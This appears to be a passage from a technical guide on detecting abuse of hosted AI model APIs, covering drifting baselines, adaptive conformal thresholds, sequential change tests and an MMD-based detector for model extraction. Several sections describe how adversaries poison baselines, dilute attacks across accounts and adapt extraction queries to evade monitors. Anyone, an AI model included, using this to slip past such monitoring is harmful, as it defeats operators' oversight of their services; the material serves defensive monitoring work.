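A threshold that is right today can be badly wrong a month later. If the 40-request account grows by 10% a week and the operator freezes its baseline for four weeks, the account will average 58.6 requests an hour, but its baseline will still be 40. Under a Poisson model, the chance that a normal hour reaches the 65-request threshold rises from about 0.0002 to about 0.2, so false alarms come roughly once every five hours instead of once every 5,800.

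A wider predictive distribution reduces the problem but does not solve it. The LGCP threshold of 139 produces 48 false alerts a day across 100,000 accounts. If usage on every account grew by 10% a week, the same threshold would produce more than 4,000 a day after four weeks.

A frozen baseline also fails when usage falls, but this failure doesn't trigger alerts. If the customer's own traffic drops to an average of 20 requests an hour, a thief who adds 30 raises the average to only 50. The hourly total then reaches the alert threshold of 65 in 2.4% of hours, down from 74% before the drop.

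### Four kinds of change

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change after deployment: users' prompts, the user population, the documents a system retrieves, the model itself and adversarial use. These changes appear in event counts as cycles, gradual growth, abrupt shifts or changes in the mix of users. Nixon and colleagues' year-long trace contained weekly cycles, a rise and fall in volume, and a move to newer models.

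A baseline that includes predictable cycles doesn't need updating for them, but it does need enough history to estimate them. Twelve weeks of autumn logs can't show how an account behaves in late December. Gradual growth changes the rate in small steps, so no day looks very different from the one before. An abrupt, lasting shift, such as one caused by a price cut or the release of a new AI model, moves the rate to a new level within hours.

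A change in the mix of users can make the baseline wrong even when the average stays the same. If an account switches from 40 chat requests an hour to five agent prompts an hour that each trigger eight model calls, it still averages 40 calls an hour, but the threshold of 65 now produces a false alarm about every 15 hours.

### Known dates and regular refits

An operator that knows the date of a change can add a covariate for it, as with the launch term in the LGCP. Past releases can supply the prior for the covariate's effect. If traffic on similar accounts rose by an average of 0.2 on the log scale after earlier releases, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the account averaging 40 requests an hour should average about 49 after the next one, with a 95% range of 36 to 66 for that average.

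For changes without a known date, the usual remedy is to refit the model on a schedule:

1. Take the last 12 weeks of logs and remove the hours that reviewers judged abusive.
2. Fit a new baseline without the latest week, and compare how well the old and new baselines predict that week.
3. If the new one does better, refit it with the latest week included and put it into service.
4. Keep the old version so that the operator can restore it.

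The comparison in step 2 can mislead if an attack is under way, because a baseline fitted to the attack's early weeks will predict its later weeks better.

A refit can also lag behind growth. If traffic has grown by 10% a week for at least 12 weeks, a plain average of the previous 12 weeks is 43% below the current rate. For an account that now sends 58.6 requests an hour, that average is 33, which is further off than the frozen baseline of 40. A trend term removes the lag while growth continues, but it overshoots when growth stops.

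### Exponential forgetting

Instead of refitting in steps, the operator can let old data lose weight continuously. After each hour with y requests, when the daily and weekly cycle predicted e, the software updates two totals:

O = ρO + y and E = ρE + e

where ρ is slightly below 1. The ratio O/E is the factor by which the operator multiplies the next hour's prediction. With ρ = 0.9959, an observation loses half its weight in a week.

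The half-life determines how the baseline responds to growth and theft. For simplicity, the table assumes that before the thief arrives, the account sends 40 requests every hour, day and night.

| Half-life | Shortfall after long growth of 10% a week | Predicted count one week after a thief starts adding 30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% | 70 |
| One week | 12% | 55 |
| Four weeks | 35% | 45 |

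With a one-day half-life, the baseline follows the growing customer's usage closely, but after a week it also treats the thief's traffic as normal. Lengthening the half-life to four weeks keeps the thief's traffic looking anomalous, but it also makes every growing customer look anomalous.

An LGCP fitted with a filter also gives observations less influence as they age. In the steady state that Solin and colleagues describe, every new observation gets the same weight if the measurement noise is constant, so the influence of older ones fades at a fixed rate. That rate depends on the length-scales and variances of the covariance function, so an operator who re-estimates them online changes it too.

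### Changepoints and resets

Forgetting is a poor response to an abrupt shift, because the baseline passes through weeks of values that describe neither the old usage nor the new. The operator can instead look for the time of the change and start again from there:

1. Run a CUSUM on the counts, using the current baseline.
2. When its total crosses the threshold, stop updating the baseline and take the last time the total was zero as the estimated start of the change.
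3. Check whether the change is harmless.
4. If it is, estimate a new level from the data since the change, with a wide prior, and keep the old daily cycle until there is enough data to replace it.

If a launch takes the account from 40 to 400 requests an hour, the CUSUM crosses its threshold in the first hour. A reset then would use only one hour of data, which might be a brief burst, so it's safer to wait a day or more before setting the new level.

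The choice of detector matters because the software repeats the test indefinitely. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared three detectors on pipelines in which an AI judge grades a system's answers. A rolling z-test, which doesn't correct for repeated testing, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, controlled its false-alarm rate but missed a subtle real change. A sequential test based on accumulated bets had a false-alarm rate of 3% and detected 97% of the drifts in one dataset and 83% to 100% in the other.

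Adapting thresholds to each new regime can also simply make a detector flag more cases, normal ones included. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) describes a method that combines windows of 50, 100 and 500 steps. Their software declares a new regime when the mean moves by more than two standard deviations or the spread changes sharply, and flags an anomaly only when two rules agree. On chip-manufacturing data, the method found 30 of 143 defects, compared with 6 for a fixed threshold. False positives rose from 12 to 81, or from 0.7% to 5% of normal cases.

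The two detectors had such different false-positive rates that the test can't separate the benefit of adaptation from the benefit of a lower threshold. The method sets its limits with a rule of thumb, 1.5 standard deviations, which doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

### Movement shared by the whole platform

When a new model makes thousands of customers busier, resetting each account separately repeats the same work thousands of times. A hierarchical model avoids this by adding a shared curve g(t) to the log rate of every account in a group:

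f_a(t) = β₀ + b_a + g(t) + u_a(t).

A quick way to approximate the group's shared factor each hour is to divide each account's count by its predicted count and take the median ratio. Accounts with very low expected counts should be excluded because their ratios are too noisy.

If the median account is 30% busier than predicted after a release, the prediction for the 40-request account rises to 52. Under a Poisson model, a count of 65 or more then has a probability of about 0.05, so it no longer warrants an alert. A few huge customers dominate a platform's total traffic but barely affect the median.

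Each group needs to be large and made up of similar accounts. A release aimed at programmers may double the traffic of coding agents and leave chat accounts unchanged, so a single adjustment factor would be wrong for both. In a group of only 20 accounts, 11 abusive ones could set the median and make their own extra traffic look normal.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The methods so far change the predicted rate. An operator can also leave the model alone and adjust the alert threshold according to how often alerts occur. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed this approach for prediction intervals. For anomaly detection, the software raises an alert when an hour's conformal p-value is at most α_t, and then updates the cutoff:

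α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target alert rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if hour t triggered an alert and 0 otherwise. An alert lowers the cutoff, which makes the next alert harder to trigger, and an hour without one raises the cutoff slightly.

With a target of 1%, a starting cutoff of 0.01 and γ = 0.005, an alert in the first hour lowers the cutoff to 0.01 + 0.005 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.00505. A second alert in the next hour lowers it to 0.0001, and a quiet third hour raises it to 0.00015. An alert in the fourth hour then lowers it to −0.0048. No p-value is below zero, so the software can't raise an alert for the next 96 hours, whatever the account does.

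Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, whatever process generated the data,

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

In the example, the right-hand side is 199/T. Because the cutoff can never fall below −γ, the same derivation gives a much tighter limit on excess alerts. The account can trigger at most αT + 3 alerts in T hours, or 10 in a month. The looser limit of 199/T mainly restricts how long the alert rate can stay too low.

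The guarantee therefore covers the long-run frequency of alerts, not the validity of any particular alert. A program that raised alerts at random in 1% of hours could satisfy it without detecting anything. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

The rule also treats correct alerts as errors, so a thief who triggers three alerts in a row can silence the detector for days. To avoid this, the operator can set err_t to 1 only when reviewers find that an alert was false. The limit of αT + 3 then applies to false alarms, but it loosens if reviews are late, because more alerts can occur before the cutoff moves.

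The step size, γ, needs to be chosen carefully when the target alert rate is low. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 with a target error rate of 10%, so one error lowers the cutoff only from 0.1 to 0.0955. With the same γ and a target of one in 50,000, a single alert would prevent further alerts for about 5.7 years on an account tested hourly. A smaller γ avoids this, but the cutoff then responds more slowly to real changes.

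Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices, refitting the forecasting model each day to the latest 1,250 trading days. With a fixed cutoff, the intervals' coverage strayed far from the 90% target in some periods, including the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. With the adaptive cutoff, the two-year average coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. The main comparison used four stocks on which the fixed cutoff clearly failed, but the adaptive cutoff performed well on all 12 examined. These results concern the error rate of prediction intervals, so they provide little evidence about detecting abuse.

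### Reweighting the calibration scores

Another way to keep a threshold current is to give more weight to the calibration scores that best resemble present usage. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, start from a general bound on the false-alarm probability:

P(false alarm) ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1).

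Each old score i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and W is the sum of the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with old score i, and it is zero when the scores are exchangeable. Giving low weights to scores from before a change therefore tightens the bound.

Even small distances matter at strict thresholds. If half the weight is on scores from before a price change, and each of those scores has a distance of 0.02, the bound is α + 0.01. When α is one in 50,000, that bound is about 500 times the target rate. The actual rate may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

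Forgetting also reduces the effective number of scores, W, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/(W + 1). With exponential weights on one account's hourly scores, an alert rate of one in 50,000 requires a half-life of about four years, so old scores barely lose weight. Pooling comparable scores from 100,000 accounts solves this because it gives the operator enough new scores every hour. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from past p-values instead of fixing a half-life, so old scores from a similar part of a recurring cycle can keep a high weight.

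When the mix of users changes, it is natural to weight each group's old scores by its new share of accounts divided by its old share. Suppose coding agents grow from 20% to 40% of accounts, and the rest are chat accounts. Coding agents' scores exceed the alarm threshold in 1% of normal hours, compared with 0.1% for chat accounts. The overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.28% to 0.46%, although neither group has changed its behavior. Weighting coding agents' old scores by 2 and chat accounts' by 0.75 corrects the threshold.

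*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) combines this kind of reweighting with a test of whether it is sufficient. One sequential test monitors only the model's inputs. When it detects a shift, the software starts estimating weights and stops adding new data to the calibration set. The main test raises an alarm if the weighted p-values still look wrong. For usage logs, the inputs could be account types, and the main test could use the counts given those types. An alarm from the main test alone would suggest that behavior within account types has changed.

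On medical-expenditure data with a harmless shift in the population, the unweighted test raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. On harmful shifts in the same dataset, the weighted test raised an alarm after 115.8 observations on average, the unweighted one after 114.8, and an earlier method that tracked prediction errors directly after 536.6. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory, which requires that each observation depend on earlier ones only through their values, not their order. Raw usage counts with persistent busy periods violate this condition, because a recent busy hour is more informative about the next hour than an old one is.

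### Sequential tests and their reference sets

A running total of bets on p-values can reveal drift as well as slow theft. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a procedure in which the analyst reports a change if the total reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 5%.

In the standard conformal test, each new score joins the reference set for later ones. The formula in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) implies that, after T normal observations, the next ℓ observations can move the p-value by up to ℓ/(T + ℓ). Suppose an account has one week of normal hourly scores, and then a thief's activity pushes every new score above all of them. The first p-value is 1/169, or 0.006. The typical p-value rises to 0.25 after a week and 0.40 after four weeks, so the theft looks ordinary even though nobody has refitted the baseline. *Tracking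 the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that such tests often missed a harmful shift present from the start. Even when the shift began later, only a small fraction of them detected one that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

Keeping the reference set fixed prevents this contamination but makes successive results dependent, because an unlucky set affects all of them. For example, many normal scores may exceed the highest reference score. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate exactly how often this should occur. With n reference scores, the probability that the next score takes rank j is

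(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where t is the number of the new observation and N_j is how many earlier ones took that rank. With 99 reference scores, the top rank has a probability of 1% at first. If five of the next 50 scores beat the whole reference set, the probability for the following score is 6/150, or 4%. The test therefore bets against 4% rather than 1%.

This correction weakens the signal from a lasting shift, because the longer the shift lasts, the more it resembles the effect of an unlucky reference set. With 100 reference scores and a shift present from the start, the average signal per observation falls to about a tenth of its initial size by the 900th observation. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed number of reference scores limits the power of any distribution-free method. One of their tests checks whether scores have moved from the middle of the distribution to both ends, which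 could help detect a switch from chat to agents that leaves the average count unchanged.

Like other betting totals, these tests react more slowly to a change that follows a long quiet period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured this delay in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, using simulated data and a fixed reference set. An existing test took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate shift and 216 to detect the same shift after 4,000 normal observations. At one observation per hour, that is a nine-day delay after five and a half months of normal use. Their alternative starts a new test at every step and divides the initial stake among these tests, so some of the stake is still unused when the change comes. In an image-recognition experiment, it needed 51 observations to detect a shift after 8,000 normal images, compared with 245 for the existing test.

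Some slowing is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which controls the average time between them. It adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of a change and resets after each alarm. In the medical-expenditure test, it reduced the average delay from 115.8 observations to 102.1.

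### Telling a thief from a growing customer

None of these methods resolves the conflict between adapting to change and detecting it, because a successful product and a stolen key can produce the same counts. An abuser can also raise the rate slowly so that the baseline rises with it.

One compromise is to run a fast and a slow baseline side by side. The fast one detects sudden bursts, and the slow one detects lasting increases that the fast one has already adapted to. If each gets half the permitted false-alarm rate, the Poisson threshold for the 40-request account rises only from 69 to 71. The bigger drawback is that reviewers would also have to examine harmless growth. With half-lives of one day and four weeks, a week of theft at 30 extra requests an hour raises the fast baseline's prediction to 1.56 times the slow one's, and sustained growth of 10% a week raises it to 1.52 times. A trend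 term in the slow baseline would distinguish theft from sustained growth, but not from growth that has just begun.

Delayed updating keeps recent data out of the baseline for a fixed period, such as two weeks, so that reviewers have time to find and remove abuse before it affects the predictions. However, this means the baseline is always out of date. With a two-week delay and 10% weekly growth, a baseline without a trend term would be 17% too low. A launch that takes an account from 40 to 400 requests an hour would trigger an alert every hour for two weeks, 336 in total, unless the software groups them into one case.

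With reviewed resets, the baseline stays frozen after a changepoint alarm until someone decides whether the new level is legitimate. This is the best protection against a theft becoming part of the baseline, but it takes the most labor. Two reviewers who together can handle 48 cases a day would need more than three months to review 5,000 accounts flagged after a popular model release.

The operator can reduce that work by approving the shared change once for the whole group. Each account's baseline should then rise only by the group's typical factor, not to the account's own new level. If the release raised typical usage by 30%, an account that went from 40 to 70 requests an hour gets a new baseline of 52. The remaining 18 requests an hour still count as evidence against the account.

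## When adversaries produce the activity

In the examples so far, the thief adds 10 or 30 requests an hour whatever the operator does. A real adversary may know that the operator uses a baseline and adjust to it. The adversary always controls some of the new activity. If the operator regularly updates the baseline from recent logs, the adversary also supplies some of the data used to build it.

### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

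The conformal guarantee covers only normal activity. An adversary who abuses one account out of 100,000 doesn't change the scores of the others, so the false-alarm rate for those other accounts stays at or below one in 50,000, however inventive the abuse. This holds only if the calibration data contains no abuse and the abuse doesn't change how honest customers behave. A flood of requests would violate the second condition if it slowed the service and made honest customers' programs retry failed calls.

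Detection has no such guarantee, because the adversary chooses what the abusive activity looks like. If a test flags normal windows with probability α, the probability that it flags abusive ones is at most

α + TV(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of normal and abusive windows. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes. For the employee who writes fraudulent emails at the usual 40 requests an hour, the distance is zero, so an alert comes once in 50,000 hours, as it does for everyone else. For a thief who adds 2 requests an hour, the distance is about 0.12. No test of a single hour's count can flag the thief's hours more than about 12 percentage points more often than normal ones, and a test that achieved this would flag almost half of all normal hours.

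Abuse in the calibration data also removes the false-alarm guarantee, and an adversary may want to cause more false alarms. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, demonstrated such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. An attacker who supplied 101 messages, about 1% of the training set, made SpamBayes block or mark as unsure so much legitimate mail that the filter became unusable.

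### Pooling linked accounts

Suppose one person controls 25 accounts and adds 10 requests an hour to each account's expected 40. Under a Poisson baseline, each account is only 1.6 standard deviations above its mean. The total across all 25 accounts is 250 requests above the expected 1,000, or 7.9 standard deviations.

Request counts from real accounts vary more than Poisson counts. With a log-rate standard deviation of σ = 0.3, each count has a variance of 191. If the accounts vary independently, the variance of the total is about 4,770, and the 250 extra requests amount to 3.6 standard deviations. If all 25 rates rise and fall together, the variance is 1,000 + 1,000² × 0.094, or about 95,000, and the same requests amount to only 0.8 standard deviations. Pooling then barely helps, because a single account is already 0.7 standard deviations above its mean.

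Most groups will fall between these extremes. For n accounts with expected count μ, the variance of the total is

nμ + nμ²v[1 + (n − 1)r]

where v = exp(σ²) − 1 and r is the correlation between the accounts' rates. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces the score in the example to 2.1. With that correlation the score can never exceed 2.6, however many accounts the adversary uses in this way and the operator pools.

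Much of the shared variation, such as the effect of a public holiday, also affects accounts outside the group. The operator can correct for it by dividing by the median ratio of observed to predicted counts in comparable accounts. If this removes all the extra variation in the example, the score returns to 7.9. The correction won't remove variation specific to the 25 accounts, such as changes in the workload of one company that owns them all.

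The operator also has to know which accounts to pool. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 accounts from 100,000, far too many to search, so the operator has to form groups from other evidence, such as shared payment cards. Suppose the operator scores 10,000 groups every hour and allows them half of the 48 daily false alerts, or one false alert per 10,000 tests. With independent extra variation, the threshold is then about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the 250 extra requests push the score past it in about a third of hours. Groups that are too broad dilute the signal. If the 25 accounts are pooled in a group of 250, the score falls from 3.6 to 1.1.

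### Limits on baseline shifting

A baseline that adapts to customers' growth can also adapt to abuse, but the operator can limit how fast. Suppose the baseline is an exponentially weighted moving average that gives each new period a weight of a = 0.05, and the software counts that period's activity as at most c = 1.3 times the current baseline. Even if activity reaches the cap every period, each update raises the baseline by only a(c − 1) = 1.5%. The baseline therefore needs at least ln 2/ln 1.015, or about 47, updates to double. That takes about two days with hourly updates, nearly seven weeks with daily ones and almost eleven months with weekly ones.

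This cap limits how fast the baseline can shift but not how far, because the cap rises with the baseline. After 94 updates, the baseline could be four times its original level. A lower cap would slow the worst case, but the baseline could then fall behind honest customers whose traffic grows quickly. With daily updates, the current cap lets the baseline rise by at most 1.5% a day, or 11% a week, which is barely enough to keep up with the customer whose traffic rises by 10% a week. That customer's activity already runs 27% above the baseline, close to the cap.

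A frozen reference limits the total shift. The operator stores a baseline from a period that reviewers have checked and never updates it automatically. The working baseline can still adapt, but it can't rise above, say, 1.5 times the reference until a person reviews the account. The 40-request account's working baseline can't pass 60 without a review, and reaching 60 takes at least 28 updates.

This limit also triggers more reviews of honest growth. A customer growing by 10% a week reaches it in just over four weeks, and 5,000 such customers would need about 170 reviews a day. The operator can reduce this number by letting the reference rise with the median growth of comparable accounts, provided the adversary controls well under half of those accounts.

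*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derives limits of this kind for a detector used in network security. The detector scores each new point by its distance from the mean of past points and flags any point farther away than a fixed radius. When each point is a single measurement, the detector is a moving average with a fixed tolerance. The adversary knows the method and the data and can add points, but can't change anyone else's. The table gives the largest shift in the mean, in radii, after the adversary has added i points.

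| Training data | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| All past points, starting with n | ln(1 + i/n) |
| Moving average with weight 1/n, all new points from the adversary | i/n |
| Moving average with weight 1/n, a share ν of new points from the adversary | ν/(1 − ν) on average, for any i |

If the detector keeps all its data, an adversary needs 147n points to move the mean by five radii, because each new point has less influence than the one before. Such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. With a moving average, the same shift takes only 5n points. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with a finite memory is not secure unless something limits the adversary's share of the data.

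Each of the adversary's points can push the mean outward by 1/n of a radius. Once the mean has moved by D radii, each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. These effects cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives the limit D = ν/(1 − ν). An adversary who supplies 5% of the data can therefore shift the mean by about 0.05 radii on average, and one who supplies half can shift it by one radius. The proof assumes that honest data stay centred on the original mean and that the detector accepts all of them.

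Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks of 20 types. For one type, the theory implied that an adversary must control 15.2% of the training data to hide the attack. In simulation, the adversary succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Across all 20 types, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%. These shares are low because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. By the same formula, an adversary would need to control half of the training data to hide activity a full radius outside.

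The share of baseline data that an adversary affects depends on which accounts the operator uses. If the baseline is fitted to one account, the share can be 100%, because the adversary may own the account or add requests to it in every hour. An adversary with 25 accounts affects 0.025% of the data in a baseline fitted to 100,000 accounts. A baseline fitted to many similar accounts is therefore much harder to shift, although it fits each account less closely.

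*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a longer report, also derives a limit for detectors with a bounded false-positive rate. A shifted mean leaves some honest points on the far side outside the radius, so false positives are a useful warning. An operator who sees more false alarms on trusted accounts can stop updating the baseline until someone finds the cause.

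### Robust estimation

Robust statistics reduce the influence of a minority of extreme values. For example, eleven afternoon counts of 33, 35, 37, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43, 45 and 47 have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 53. If abuse raises the last two counts to 120, the mean rises to 53, the standard deviation to 33 and the limit to 153.

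The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoid this. The MAD is the median distance from the median:

MAD = median |xᵢ − median(x)|.

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation for Gaussian data. In the example, the median is 40 and the MAD is 3 with or without the abuse, so the limit stays at 53. Both statistics have a breakdown point of 50%, so an adversary has to control half of the data to move them arbitrarily far.

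Abusive counts shift the median even when they are a minority. If a fraction ε of the counts is abusive and very high, the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the normal counts. For a Poisson account with a mean of 40, that is about 42 when ε is 20% and 46 when it is 40%. Robust estimation fails against a thief who adds requests every hour, because every count since the theft began is abnormal. These counts fill half of a 12-week training window after six weeks, and the median becomes unreliable before then, so the operator still needs the frozen reference.

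In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a robust detector on traffic from Abilene, a research network that connected 12 sites in the United States. They started from a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). This detector learns the few patterns in which traffic on the network's links usually varies together, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. They trained it on one week of data and tested it on the next, adding a simulated denial-of-service attack to each of 144 traffic flows in every five-minute interval.

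With clean training data, the PCA detector missed 3.67% of attacks. The researchers then simulated an adversary who could observe one link and who added traffic during the training week, raising the average on the affected links by 10%. The miss rate rose to 28%, and to 38% for an adversary with full knowledge of the network, which the researchers consider unrealistic. The added traffic works mainly by making the training data more variable, so that a later attack looks like ordinary variation. Old attacks in a usage log can widen an LGCP's forecasts in much the same way.

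The PCA detector also failed when the contamination grew gradually over several weeks of retraining. The simulated operator removed all flagged traffic before each weekly refit, but this caught only about 5% of the added traffic. In one test, the miss rate reached 50% within three weeks. A detector's own alerts are therefore a poor way to clean its training data. These tests used synthetic traffic with no benign drift, because the real network had changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from week to week.

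The robust version, called ANTIDOTE, finds the patterns that maximize the MAD instead of the standard deviation, and centres the data on a median. The original threshold assumed Gaussian errors and would have flagged far too much normal traffic under the robust fit. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced it with a threshold based on a Laplace distribution fitted with the median and MAD, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

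Nelson, one of the researchers, reports in his thesis that the two detectors performed similarly on clean data. With 10% added traffic, the trade-off between detections and false alarms became much worse for the PCA detector but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. The comparison used the same attack size for every flow, so it doesn't show how well ANTIDOTE would detect smaller attacks.

### Detecting model extraction from content

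In model extraction, an adversary sends many queries to a hosted model and trains a copy on the answers. Each query can look ordinary, and so can the number of queries if they come from several accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, preprint, June 2026) tests whether the content of many queries together can reveal extraction. It doesn't use the timing of requests, but it sets thresholds from normal traffic, as a rate baseline does.

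The method works as follows:

1. A fixed language encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The software collects a window of 1,500 new queries and draws 20 reference batches of the same size from past normal queries.
3. It compares the window with each reference batch using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and averages the 20 results.
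4. It raises an alert if the average exceeds the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between pairs of normal batches.

The squared MMD between batches X and Y is

(average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y).

This value is zero on average if both batches come from the same distribution. It rises if the distributions differ, because queries then resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch.

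Liu and colleagues used 14 pairs of attack and normal queries from four published extraction methods. In one pair, the attack queries explored medical knowledge and the normal ones were medical questions from real chatbot users. Other pairs consisted of text derived from Wikipedia and either movie reviews or news articles. They mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions, which imitates an attack hidden in other traffic or spread across accounts. They averaged the main results over three random seeds.

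The table gives the percentage of windows flagged, averaged over the 14 pairs, for MMD and two of the six older methods that the researchers adapted for comparison.

| Method | False alarms | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

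Detection rates varied widely around the 59.0% average. At an attack share of 5%, MMD detected every window for two of the pairs but only 4% of windows for two others, which mixed Wikipedia text with reading-comprehension questions. The methods are also hard to compare because their false-alarm rates differ so much. The Mahalanobis score, which measures each query's distance from the centre of normal queries, found more of the most diluted attacks but flagged one normal window in seven.

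Juuti and colleagues published PRADA in 2019 to detect attacks on image classifiers. It measures the distance between each query and its nearest neighbour and checks whether these distances follow a normal distribution. According to Liu and colleagues, the original paper reported 100% detection with no false positives. When they applied the original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of normal users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', so an alert did not indicate an attack. This was partly because attack queries can be either more or less alike than normal ones. In the adapted version, flagging deviations in both directions raised PRADA's average detection rate by 30.4 points.

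MMD's false-alarm rate of 0.3% may not hold for real customers. The researchers drew each normal test window at random from the same dataset as the reference queries, so the two were similar by construction. A law firm's 1,500 requests are not a random sample of everyone's requests, so the firm could look anomalous for as long as it used the service. The estimate is also based on only six or seven false alarms in 2,100 test windows, and those windows reuse the same normal queries.

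Even if the rate held, 100,000 accounts that each sent 40 requests an hour around the clock would fill 64,000 windows a day. About 190 of those windows would raise false alarms, four times what two reviewers can handle. A window took about 1.3 seconds in the researchers' timing test, so processing all 64,000 would take one such computer more than 23 hours a day.

### Why small windows lose power

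On five of the pairs, Liu and colleagues also varied the window size. Cutting the window from 1,500 queries to 100 lowered the detection rate from 74.4% to 1.2% when attacks made up 5% of queries, and from 93.6% to 4.8% when they made up 10%. This drop follows from the formula for MMD. If a fraction ρ of the queries in a window are attacks, the window's average position moves a fraction ρ of the way from normal to attack traffic. MMD squares this distance, so the signal is proportional to ρ². The random variation in the score is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the window size. Halving the attack share therefore requires a window about four times as long to keep the same detection rate.

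Long windows delay detection for small customers. An account that sends 40 requests an hour takes 37.5 hours to fill a window of 1,500 requests. If the operator pools 25 linked accounts that each send 50 an hour, together they fill the window in 72 minutes. Pooling shortens the delay for content tests as well as for counts, but normal accounts in the same pool dilute the signal.

### An attacker who adapts

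Liu and colleagues tested an attack meant to copy a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. They also tested two adapted versions that chose queries partly for their resemblance to normal traffic. At an attack share of 5%, MMD detected 84.0% of the original attack's windows, compared with 70.0% and 78.0% for the adapted versions. At shares of 10% or more, it detected every window from all three.

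Adapting the attack lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67% in both versions. Guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so the copy lost around a third of its improvement over guessing. The drop in detection is less certain. Each test had 50 windows, so detection rates of 84%, 78% and 70% mean 42, 39 and 35 detections, and differences this small could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues note that a stronger attacker might keep more of the copy's accuracy while matching normal traffic more closely.

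### Attack queries in the reference data

The researchers then added attack queries to the supposedly normal reference data and recalculated the threshold. With 1% contamination, the false-alarm rate in this test stayed at 1.1%, but the detection rate at an attack share of 5% fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

As described earlier, outliers in a conformal calibration set usually lower the false-alarm rate, because abuse adds high scores to the set and raises the threshold. Here, abuse has the opposite effect because it changes the reference itself. Both batches in each calibration comparison contain about 5% attack queries, so they match and the threshold stays low. A clean window lacks those queries, so it looks abnormal.

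By the same argument as for window size, the signal should depend on the difference between the attack share in the window and the attack share in the reference, regardless of which is larger. The results closely match this prediction.

| Attack share in reference | Attack share in window | Difference | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | 59.7% |
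| 5% | 0% | 5 points | 62.7% (false alarms) |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 57.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 62.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 93.9% (false alarms) |

An attack that has run steadily since before the reference period is the hardest to find, because the reference contains the same share of attack queries as the new traffic. A surge in false alarms on clean traffic is the operator's best clue. To reduce the risk, Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted reference data and controlling every update to it.

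### Why a 95th-percentile threshold gave 0.3% false alarms

If normal windows had the same score distribution as the calibration comparisons, 5% of them would exceed the 95th percentile. The observed rate was 0.3% because each calibration score compares one pair of batches, while each test score is an average over 20 reference batches. The averages vary less, so they rarely reach a threshold set from single comparisons.

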